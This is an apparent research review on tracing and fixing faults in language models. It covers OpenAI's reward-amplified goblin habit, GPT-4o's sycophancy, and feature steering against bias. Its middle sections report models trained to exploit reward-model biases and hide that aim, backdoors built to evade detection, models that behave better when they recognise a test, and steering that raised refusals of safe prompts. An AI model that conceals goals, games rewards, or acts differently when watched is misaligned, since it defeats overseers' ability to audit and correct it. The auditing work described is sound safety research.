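The prompt explained part of this, but it didn't contain the word "goblin", and OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins were compared with replies to the same task that did not, so that a difference in subject matter could not account for the result. The reward signal that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It favoured the replies with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, although that figure does not measure how strong the preference was.

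### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. But when it tracked mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 replies with the prompt, they might rise from 2 to 4 without it. The second increase is easy to overlook, but it affects nearly everyone who uses the product.

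This can happen because the same weights produce every reply, whatever the prompt. OpenAI also describes a loop through which later training can strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the replies that earn a high reward contain a goblin.
3. Training makes such replies more likely, so the model produces more goblins.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's replies as examples for fine-tuning.
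5. The model learns from these examples to mention goblins more readily still.

The reuse in step 4 matters because a goblin reply can enter the fine-tuning data without its Nerdy prompt, and the next model then learns the metaphor as part of its ordinary style. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were used as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

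The evidence for the faulty reward and the spread is good, but the evidence for the loop is more circumstantial because OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the reused examples. The spread within reinforcement learning and the reuse of examples may both have contributed, in unknown proportions.

### GPT-5.5 and the ban on creatures

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These measures addressed the cause, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

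Employees noticed mentions of the creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The habit could carry over from chat to a programming tool because OpenAI no longer trained a separate model for code. Romain Huet of OpenAI said the company merged the two model lines with GPT-5.4 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Rolling back would have meant giving up GPT-5.5, and retraining such a model would have been too expensive to justify over a few stray metaphors. OpenAI instead added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

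The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and only in products whose prompts include it. OpenAI's account includes a command that starts Codex without the anti-goblin lines, so users can bring the habit back. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Arena doesn't add any such instruction, and it could see the creature words in GPT-5.5's replies on the site.

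Wu and colleagues warn that a list of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgments. That may be good enough for a verbal tic like the goblins, where the only complaint was about vocabulary. Flattery is harder to fix with a prompt, because a sycophantic model that stops calling every idea brilliant may still endorse a reckless one.

Users and customers still find new habits after release. In August 2026 Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* that ChatGPT had used the f-word, unprompted, about a character's actions in a casual chat about a television series. He found colleagues and Reddit users who had noticed similar swearing. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch with a version that was less prone to repeating itself, and kept the name. The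 repetition Xiaomi reported consisted of identical calls to software tools, which a developer can count exactly, yet the first version had already gone out to customers.

### Whether an internal edit could have done the job

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions editing the model's internals as a remedy. This is weak evidence about whether an edit would have worked, because OpenAI doesn't report trying one. The accounts suggest more strongly that the main difficulty was diagnosis, since most of the delay came before anyone had identified the fault or its cause. OpenAI eventually found the cause of the goblins by comparing replies and rewards, without examining the model's activations.

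By that Sunday in April, OpenAI could have edited the new version of GPT-4o to reduce its flattery. It could have put the same questions to the old and new versions, averaged the activations separately for flattering and plain replies, and subtracted the difference from the new version's activations. But it would then have had to test the edited model for side effects, whereas the old version was already familiar and ready to go back into service. The edit would have been worth the extra work only if the update contained improvements too valuable to give up.

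The case for an edit is stronger with GPT-5.5, because it had no earlier version without the fault. An edit to the weights would have taken effect in every product, including those where OpenAI doesn't write the prompt. But a direction for goblins may be active in a fairy tale as well as in a remark about a software bug. The prompt handles this with an exception for relevant mentions. An edit would have to rely on a difference in the activations between requested and unrequested goblins, and it isn't known whether GPT-5.5 has a usable one.

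Researchers have since had some success in steering models away from flattery. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each of three models that they could use to make the model more or less sycophantic. They derived these directions from 450 multiple-choice questions in which the sycophantic and independent answers differed by a single letter. Such questions are quite different from the long, personal conversations that caused concern about GPT-4o.

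OpenAI's own researchers worked with written replies. For *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 148 pairs of replies, one appropriate and one not, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt. They then needed to find which features of a sparse autoencoder were responsible, and since such a network typically has about two million features in their work, switching each one off in turn would have taken too long. They used an estimate instead:

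effect of feature i ≈ −(g · d_i) × ((h − h̄) · d_i)

As before, h is the activation and d_i is the feature's direction, while h̄ is the average activation over many prompts and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. The loss is lower when the reply is more probable. Suppose the activation lies 4 units above average along a feature's direction, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.1. The estimate is then 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4 and make the reply less likely. The researchers subtracted the estimate for the appropriate reply from the estimate for the inappropriate one, averaged the differences over all the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

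Steering with many of these features moved the model towards appropriate replies. The researchers' way of choosing features found more that worked than a simpler method based on how much each feature's activity differed between two models. They did not compare steering with a prompt or with corrective fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three OpenAI should have used on GPT-4o. They also had to know what undesirable validation looked like before they could collect any pairs.

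The feature with the largest difference was associated with outrage and extreme language, not specifically with flattery. Amplifying it in a model that had previously behaved well increased undesirable validation by 40 per cent. The same feature ranked first in a separate experiment on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Suppressing it might therefore help with both faults, but it might also make the model worse at handling political argument, since passages of political argument activated the feature most strongly.

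## Hidden behaviours planted in test models: finding what to fix

OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, and nobody can tell how many similar habits it missed, because no complete list of ChatGPT's habits exists. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask other people to find it. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether a search method works. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

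### The auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of doing whatever a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores replies during reinforcement learning, in place of human judges.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted this aim. They first trained the model on text that included fake documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model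 to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues found that the model, trained to follow 47 biases, also acted on five others that it had not been trained to follow. A set of separate habits would not explain this, so a more general aim probably lay behind them. Correcting only the chocolate recipes, by fine-tuning or by an internal edit, would have left that aim in place.

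Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

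A follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise, suggests that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Bricken's group replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a sparse autoencoder may work in such cases as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. A developer has its own training data, so it could still use the tool, but it could also search the text directly without training a second network.

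### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features it has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the list of features with ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first reads an activation h and writes a description of it, under 500 tokens long. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate:

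reward = −|h − ĥ|²

The researchers score the whole system by the share of the variation it captures:

share = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄, and the rebuilt ones lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the share is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

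The researchers then had an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model from the auditing game with various sets of tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the model's odd habits exploited biases the model had learned about as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the new tool did this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably raise the win rate, whichever other tools the agent had. These autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

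The new tool had less of an advantage over searching the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the descriptions did not help. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from there and mostly searched there instead of in the pretraining text. The tool raised their win rate but did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits, so its main use was to connect habits they had already noticed.

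The test may also have made the tool look better than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the earlier study's marking scheme undervalued evidence from inside the model, so they changed it to give that evidence more credit. They also read activations from a layer where previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

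The descriptions also often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can therefore use the descriptions as leads, but has to confirm them by other means.

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about a model's activations. They are less useful when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10 per cent in either direction, and the oracles sometimes gave confident answers that were made up. A question also gives the oracle a hint about what to say, whereas a natural language autoencoder gets no such hint.

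### What replies leave out

Internal methods should be most useful where a model's replies don't reveal the problem. For example, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it does with customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading descriptions of 50 random tokens from each test conversation. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions referred to an evaluation in more than 5 per cent of conversations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned an evaluation in its written output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, so very low rates are weak evidence that a model recognises a test.

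Reading the output worked better than reading the descriptions on a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer. The output more often mentioned being tested than the descriptions did, apparently because they sampled only 50 tokens of a very long response. But written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

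Internal methods have done less well on a wider range of planted faults. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. An auditing agent given different tools did best with those that only question the model, especially those that use another model to produce varied prompts. Some interpretability tools worked well by themselves but did not help the agent. AuditBench came out two months before natural language autoencoders, so its results don't cover them, but it does show that a good set of questions is hard to improve on.

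Researchers can also use a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation to edit the model's behaviour. They change some words in the description, rebuild an activation from each version and steer the model along the difference. They tried this on a prompt that told Opus 4.6 it would earn a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more likely, and had a larger effect than steering along a random direction. Deleting the sentence about rewards from the prompt produced an odd number every time. In a second experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and succeeded only about half the time.

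### Comparing a model with its earlier version

People usually plant a fault with a short round of extra training, so one way to find it is to compare the model before and after that training. Anthropic likens this to the "diff" tools that programmers use to check the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of rereading all million lines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made the comparison one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. Each neuron j has a fixed vector w_j, and the current activation determines how strongly the neuron adds that vector to the residual stream:

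feed-forward output = Σ a_j(h) w_j

This is the same kind of sum a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild an activation, but the model already contains the vectors, so nobody has to train a second network. Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron from the passages that activated it most and from what it added to the model's output. They then looked for neurons that differed between the original model and the fine-tuned one.

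They tried this on backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. In the models tested, the comparison located neurons behind the planted behaviour and helped an auditor identify it. Shone and Dunlap, who also used neurons to study unlearning, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. If that holds generally, a developer could label the neurons once and keep most of the labels through later updates.

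Neurons have been less successful as detectors. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has such examples would probably do better with a classifier, so neurons are more useful to somebody who doesn't yet know what to label.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that subtracts a model's old weight matrices from its new ones, finds the main directions of the difference, and flags any activation that lies unusually far along one of them. It stopped up to 100 per cent of backdoor attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2 per cent of ordinary inputs, without using the trigger or the training data. The method blocks the behaviour when it occurs, but the developer still has to remove that behaviour from the model.

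### Predicting a fault from the training data

Finding a fault before training would take less work than searching the finished model for it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *From Data to Behavior*. They ran the training examples through the model before training it on them, and averaged the last-token activations across examples. Then they asked the model test questions while steering it along this average, with strength α, at every layer. If steering changes the answers, training on the data may change them in the same way. The researchers tested the method on four datasets that each make a model favour a particular animal, person or place, though the data never mentions it. After training Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on each dataset, they asked it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table gives the percentage of answers that named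 the favoured subject.

| Favoured subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Searching the data for keywords, or asking GPT-4o to judge it, predicted zero in every case. Steering did better, and its predictions for pandas and the UK were close. But it did not predict that training would make Reagan the answer almost every time, and it predicted a rise in New York City answers when they fell. Training on ordinary data also cut the New York City answers, to 0.8 per cent, so the biased dataset may not have caused that fall.

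The prediction also depends on the strength α. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In a separate test on the Reagan data, 64 training examples gave a rate of 19.6 per cent at a strength of 2 and 10.8 per cent at 3, where the model's text was already breaking down. A developer who didn't know the true answer would have trouble deciding which rate to trust.

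For the panda data, the prediction took 449 seconds on one chip, compared with 2,519 seconds for training. Saving 35 minutes hardly matters, since the developer could train the model and test it. The method would be more useful before a large training run, but a large run would use mixed data. Every example in these experiments carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect the prediction to be harder with mixed data. Somebody also has to think of which behaviour to look for, as with the goblins.

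Screening the training data isn't enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Kim and colleagues almost eliminated several backdoors by editing weights, but they knew each trigger. Several groups have tried to work without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* introduces a benchmark for this task and finds that some techniques can detect that a model has been tampered with, but none reliably uncovers the backdoor. The hardest cases include backdoors designed to avoid detection. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes training a model so that its activations on triggered prompts match those of a clean model, which is a direct attack on any method that compares activations.

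Sometimes the model has memorised the trigger along with other training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to make a model repeat parts of its training data and then search the output for short sequences that behave like triggers. In one test, the researchers drew 510 outputs from each of 12 copies of a small model. The method is practical, but it depends on the model leaking text that contains the trigger.

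In August 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a backdoor's trigger, assuming that the auditor already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They looked for a steering vector that made the model perform the hidden action without the trigger, and compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger meant. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings of characters. The method recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

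Finding out what a backdoor affects may be easier. In *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, researchers train a reference model to match a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then look for subjects on which the two still differ. They tested this on two Llama-2 models with a planted backdoor, an arbitrary string that unlocks harmful answers. The method couldn't recover the string, but the differences on requests about explosives, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons were 4 to 6 standard deviations above normal. An auditor could therefore see that somebody had interfered with the models' refusals, which would justify corrective fine-tuning on those subjects or not using the model.

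An easier solution would be to disable any backdoor without identifying it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, uploaded mostly by individuals. Removing that direction changes the weights, so a user can't treat a difference from the original model as a sign of a backdoor.

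The researchers borrowed six questions from a 2024 Anthropic study, which had used a simple measurement of activations to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They used these questions to build a general-purpose direction, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single amount of steering switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

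A direction that reliably detects a behaviour can be useless for stopping it. Suppose a trigger adds (3, 4) to an activation, and only the second number affects the reply. The direction u = (1, 0) detects the trigger perfectly, because the first number rises by 3 whenever the trigger is present. But removing u still leaves a change of (0, 4), so the backdoor still works. Something similar may have happened in these models, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason for the failure.

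Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still choose the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so a developer who tests an edit only with multiple-choice questions may think the edit is safer than it is.

### From planted faults to natural ones

A method that finds planted faults may not find natural ones, because planting leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of random text unrelated to that subject. Steering the model along the difference in activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. An auditor could therefore identify a planted behaviour without finding a prompt that triggers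 it.

Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and uses far more data than planting a fault does. Comparing a pretrained model with the finished assistant would reveal many changes, nearly all intended. The goblin habit built up over several models, so it may not have left one clear difference between any two versions. If a natural fault is spread out like this, an auditor might need to find many small changes rather than the one large change a planted fault would leave.

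*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how well interpretability works on a model organism (a model with a planted fault) depends strongly on how its makers trained it. A high success rate may therefore be partly due to the training method, and one model organism, such as the one in the auditing game, is not enough to judge a tool.

Some planted faults, however, are harder to find than natural ones. The model in the auditing game had learned to conceal its aim, and the makers of some backdoors designed them to evade detection. GPT-4o's flattery was open, and users noticed it within a weekend. Tests with concealed faults are more relevant to sabotage, or to a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, than to most habits that users complain about.

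The best evidence that these tools work on natural faults comes from Anthropic's own models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, a user in distress had mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it.

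This made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's native language from slight clues and answer in it. An internal edit could have suppressed the guess, but correcting the faulty examples would remove its source. Interpretability helped the researchers work out which data to look for, though they could see without it that the replies were in Russian.

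## Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet: adjusting 29 internal features

Developers expect a language model to pick up social bias from its training text, and they have standard tests for it. Anyone who wants to edit the bias out therefore knows the target in advance and mainly has to find a part of the model that controls it. In October 2024 Anthropic looked for such parts among the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which it had earlier turned into Golden Gate Claude. *Evaluating feature steering* was the first quantitative test of feature steering against bias in a production-scale model. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, but much of the later work on choosing features responds to problems the test exposed.

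### The features and their usable range

The researchers chose 29 of the model's millions of features, mostly by their labels. These included gender stereotypes, ageism, racism, political neutrality, left-wing politics and opposition to abortion, and less obvious candidates such as Asian food. They steered with one feature at a time, both while the model read the question and while it answered. They varied the strength, or steering factor, from −20 to 20.

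The researchers ran the same tests on every feature. Two of them measured ability. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA covers biomedical research. A third test, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias, including age, disability and race. A typical BBQ question describes two people, such as an old man and a young one, and the model has to say which of them is bad with computers. If the passage doesn't make this clear, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The last set of questions covered opinions on abortion and immigration.

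Accuracy on MMLU was highest with factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The researchers were surprised that the range was about the same for all 29 features.

Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, give an example of the decline. They had the model complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it gave six endings, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it gave one ending, with a female nurse, and added that many nurses are men. With the feature set to 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

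### Effects that the labels did not predict

Even within the usable range, raising the gender bias awareness feature's factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. A developer who trusted the label might have turned the feature up to make the model more careful and instead made both biases worse.

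On the opinion questions, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label suggests. Unexpectedly, it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, over five times the 3.9-point change produced by the feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers.

Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", looked more useful because turning up either one tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Setting the multiple-perspectives feature to 5 reduced age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent compared with no steering, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3 per cent. This feature left accuracy on BBQ intact, but the neutrality feature reduced it slightly, possibly because the model answered "can't tell" more often. Doing so can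 lower the bias score, but it is a mistake when the passage contains the answer.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers to each, so small differences may be noise. They also don't show how the two features would affect advice or a long conversation.

### Prompts had side effects too

Anthropic compared steering with prompting in a small additional experiment. The researchers wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and asked the model both sets of opinion questions under each prompt. The table gives, in percentage points, the change between steering factors −5 and 5 for each feature and the gap between the lowest and highest results for each set of prompts.

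| What the researchers varied | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature | 50 | 21.6 |
| Feature for immigrants taking jobs | no figure given | 3.9 |
| Abortion prompts | 70.2 | 35.2 |
| Immigration prompts | 22.3 | 50.9 |

The abortion feature's effect on immigration answers was 43 per cent as large as its effect on abortion answers. For the two sets of prompts, the corresponding figures were 50 and 44 per cent, so the abortion feature was about as precise as a written instruction. But each set of prompts had its larger effect on the topic it mentioned, whereas the immigration feature barely affected immigration answers. The prompts also produced some odd results, such as more anti-abortion answers when the model was told to be generally opposed to abortion (83 per cent) than when it was told to be strongly opposed (68 per cent).

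Anthropic did not compare feature steering with corrective fine-tuning, or with steering along directions found by averaging labelled examples. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer feature steering to either method, and only a weak reason to prefer it to a prompt.

### Why a label can mislead

Labels and effects can differ because a sparse autoencoder detects a feature with one set of numbers, w_i, and has a separate direction for it, d_i, which a developer adds when steering. Anthropic used automated methods to label features from samples of the text that activates them, so a label describes what w_i responds to. The effect of adding d_i depends on how the model's later layers process it.

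Training connects the two only by requiring d_i to help rebuild the activation when the feature is active, and doesn't take into account what the model writes next. A label also tends to name a topic but not a point of view. Sexist remarks and complaints about sexism may activate the same feature, and a developer can't tell from the label which of them the model will produce when the feature is turned up.

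*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) turned this into a distinction between input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which mainly influence the words it writes. To tell them apart, the researchers first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, which gave them the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. They then calculated two scores.

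The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear among those 20. The output score measures what happens when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

P = (1 − r / V) × p

Here r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. Suppose "hair" starts at rank 2,500 in a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, with a probability of 0.0001, and amplification lifts it to rank 1 with a probability of 0.8. P rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.8, so the output score is about 0.8.

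One feature in Google's Gemma 2 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with this feature did not change the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary".

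Few features scored highly on both measures. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, while features in the middle tended to score low on both. Anthropic took its 29 features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If that model follows the same pattern, many of them may have been poor choices for steering, regardless of their labels.

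### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues therefore discard features with low output scores. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the features in the Gemma models, and steering with the rest brought the intended concepts into the text more reliably. On a standard steering benchmark, scored from 0 to 2, they report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for sparse autoencoders.

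Selection accounted for only part of that improvement. At one layer the earlier score was 0.191, but the researchers got 0.293 when they repeated the test without removing any features. Selecting features with the best threshold raised this to 0.546, a factor of 1.9. At a later layer, selection raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of 1.2.

The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. Removing features is reasonable in a study of which ones steer well, but a developer who wants to reduce age bias can't target hair instead just because the hair feature works better.

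Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, confirmed that an understandable feature is not necessarily useful. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and scored each on how well its labels predicted what activated its features and how well its features steered the model. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so in a random pair, the autoencoder with the better labels was also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

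They also proposed selecting features by amplifying each one and keeping those that most change how confident the model is about its next token. Average steering scores were 13 to 41 per cent higher than with the output-score rule, depending on the model. Autoencoders with better labels did not gain more from this method.

Both rules find features that have a strong effect on the next token. This suits a concept such as hair, which has its own vocabulary. Fairness is harder to detect this way, because a feature that makes a model treat two job applicants alike may not promote any particular word. Selecting the features with the largest effects may also favour those that most disrupt other behaviour.

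### What else steering changes

Anthropic saw damage to general ability at high steering factors, but it can also appear at useful strengths. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a feature that makes Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse requests. At the weaker of two settings, the model refused 91 per cent of unsafe prompts on one test, up from 58 per cent. But it also refused 41 per cent of safe prompts, up from 6 per cent, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8 to 58.6 per cent. The stronger setting cut accuracy to 36 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

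The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so excessive caution doesn't explain the loss in performance. Amplifying an unrelated feature, for Western philosophy, did similar damage. This suggests that the steering method causes the problem, rather than anything special about refusal.

Other studies look at side effects on behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five steering methods on three models with 17 sets of questions. These methods used directions found from examples, without sparse autoencoders. The researchers steered one kind of behaviour at a time and summarised the changes in all the others as

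entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling out. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 3, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 3.

Steering against bias was less than 20 per cent effective even when it succeeded, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests. It also changed how often two models made things up. In one model, reducing the bias measured by BBQ could increase agreement with openly toxic statements about social groups. Steering only on relevant prompts usually reduced side effects, but it did poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues think the steering switched on too often because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary ones.

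A bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effect of steering meant to reduce stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models, the kind people use as assistants, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The overall scores did not show this difference.

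Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose three tests of whether an edit is specific. An edited model should keep its general abilities, keep behaviour closely related to the target, and keep that related behaviour under unusual or hostile prompts. They tested steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. In four models with up to 8 billion weights, most methods passed the first two tests. The models stayed fluent and generally still refused plainly harmful requests. But they became easier to trick with prompts designed to get round refusals, even when the researchers had built the steering direction to preserve refusal.

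A disguised harmful request produces activations more like those of a harmless one, which may be why a push towards answering harmless requests affects it too. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have judged these edits safe.

### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan tried to identify well-behaved features in advance. He steered with 300 features in each of four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the model's predictions in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the predictions. He then fitted a formula to predict both from facts available without steering, such as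 how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours'.

The predictions were better than chance, but which ones were correct depended on the model. In GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019, features that the formula rated as clean were more stable and had less collateral spread than those it rated as messy. In Pythia-70M, the clean features were more stable, but their collateral spread was no lower. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the only difference was in collateral spread, which was 4 per cent lower for clean features in Gemma and about a quarter lower in Llama. The most informative fact about a feature also differed between models. A developer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features of its own model to fit the formula before using it on the rest. Even then, the formula predicts movement among features, which is not the same as a change in bias or honesty.

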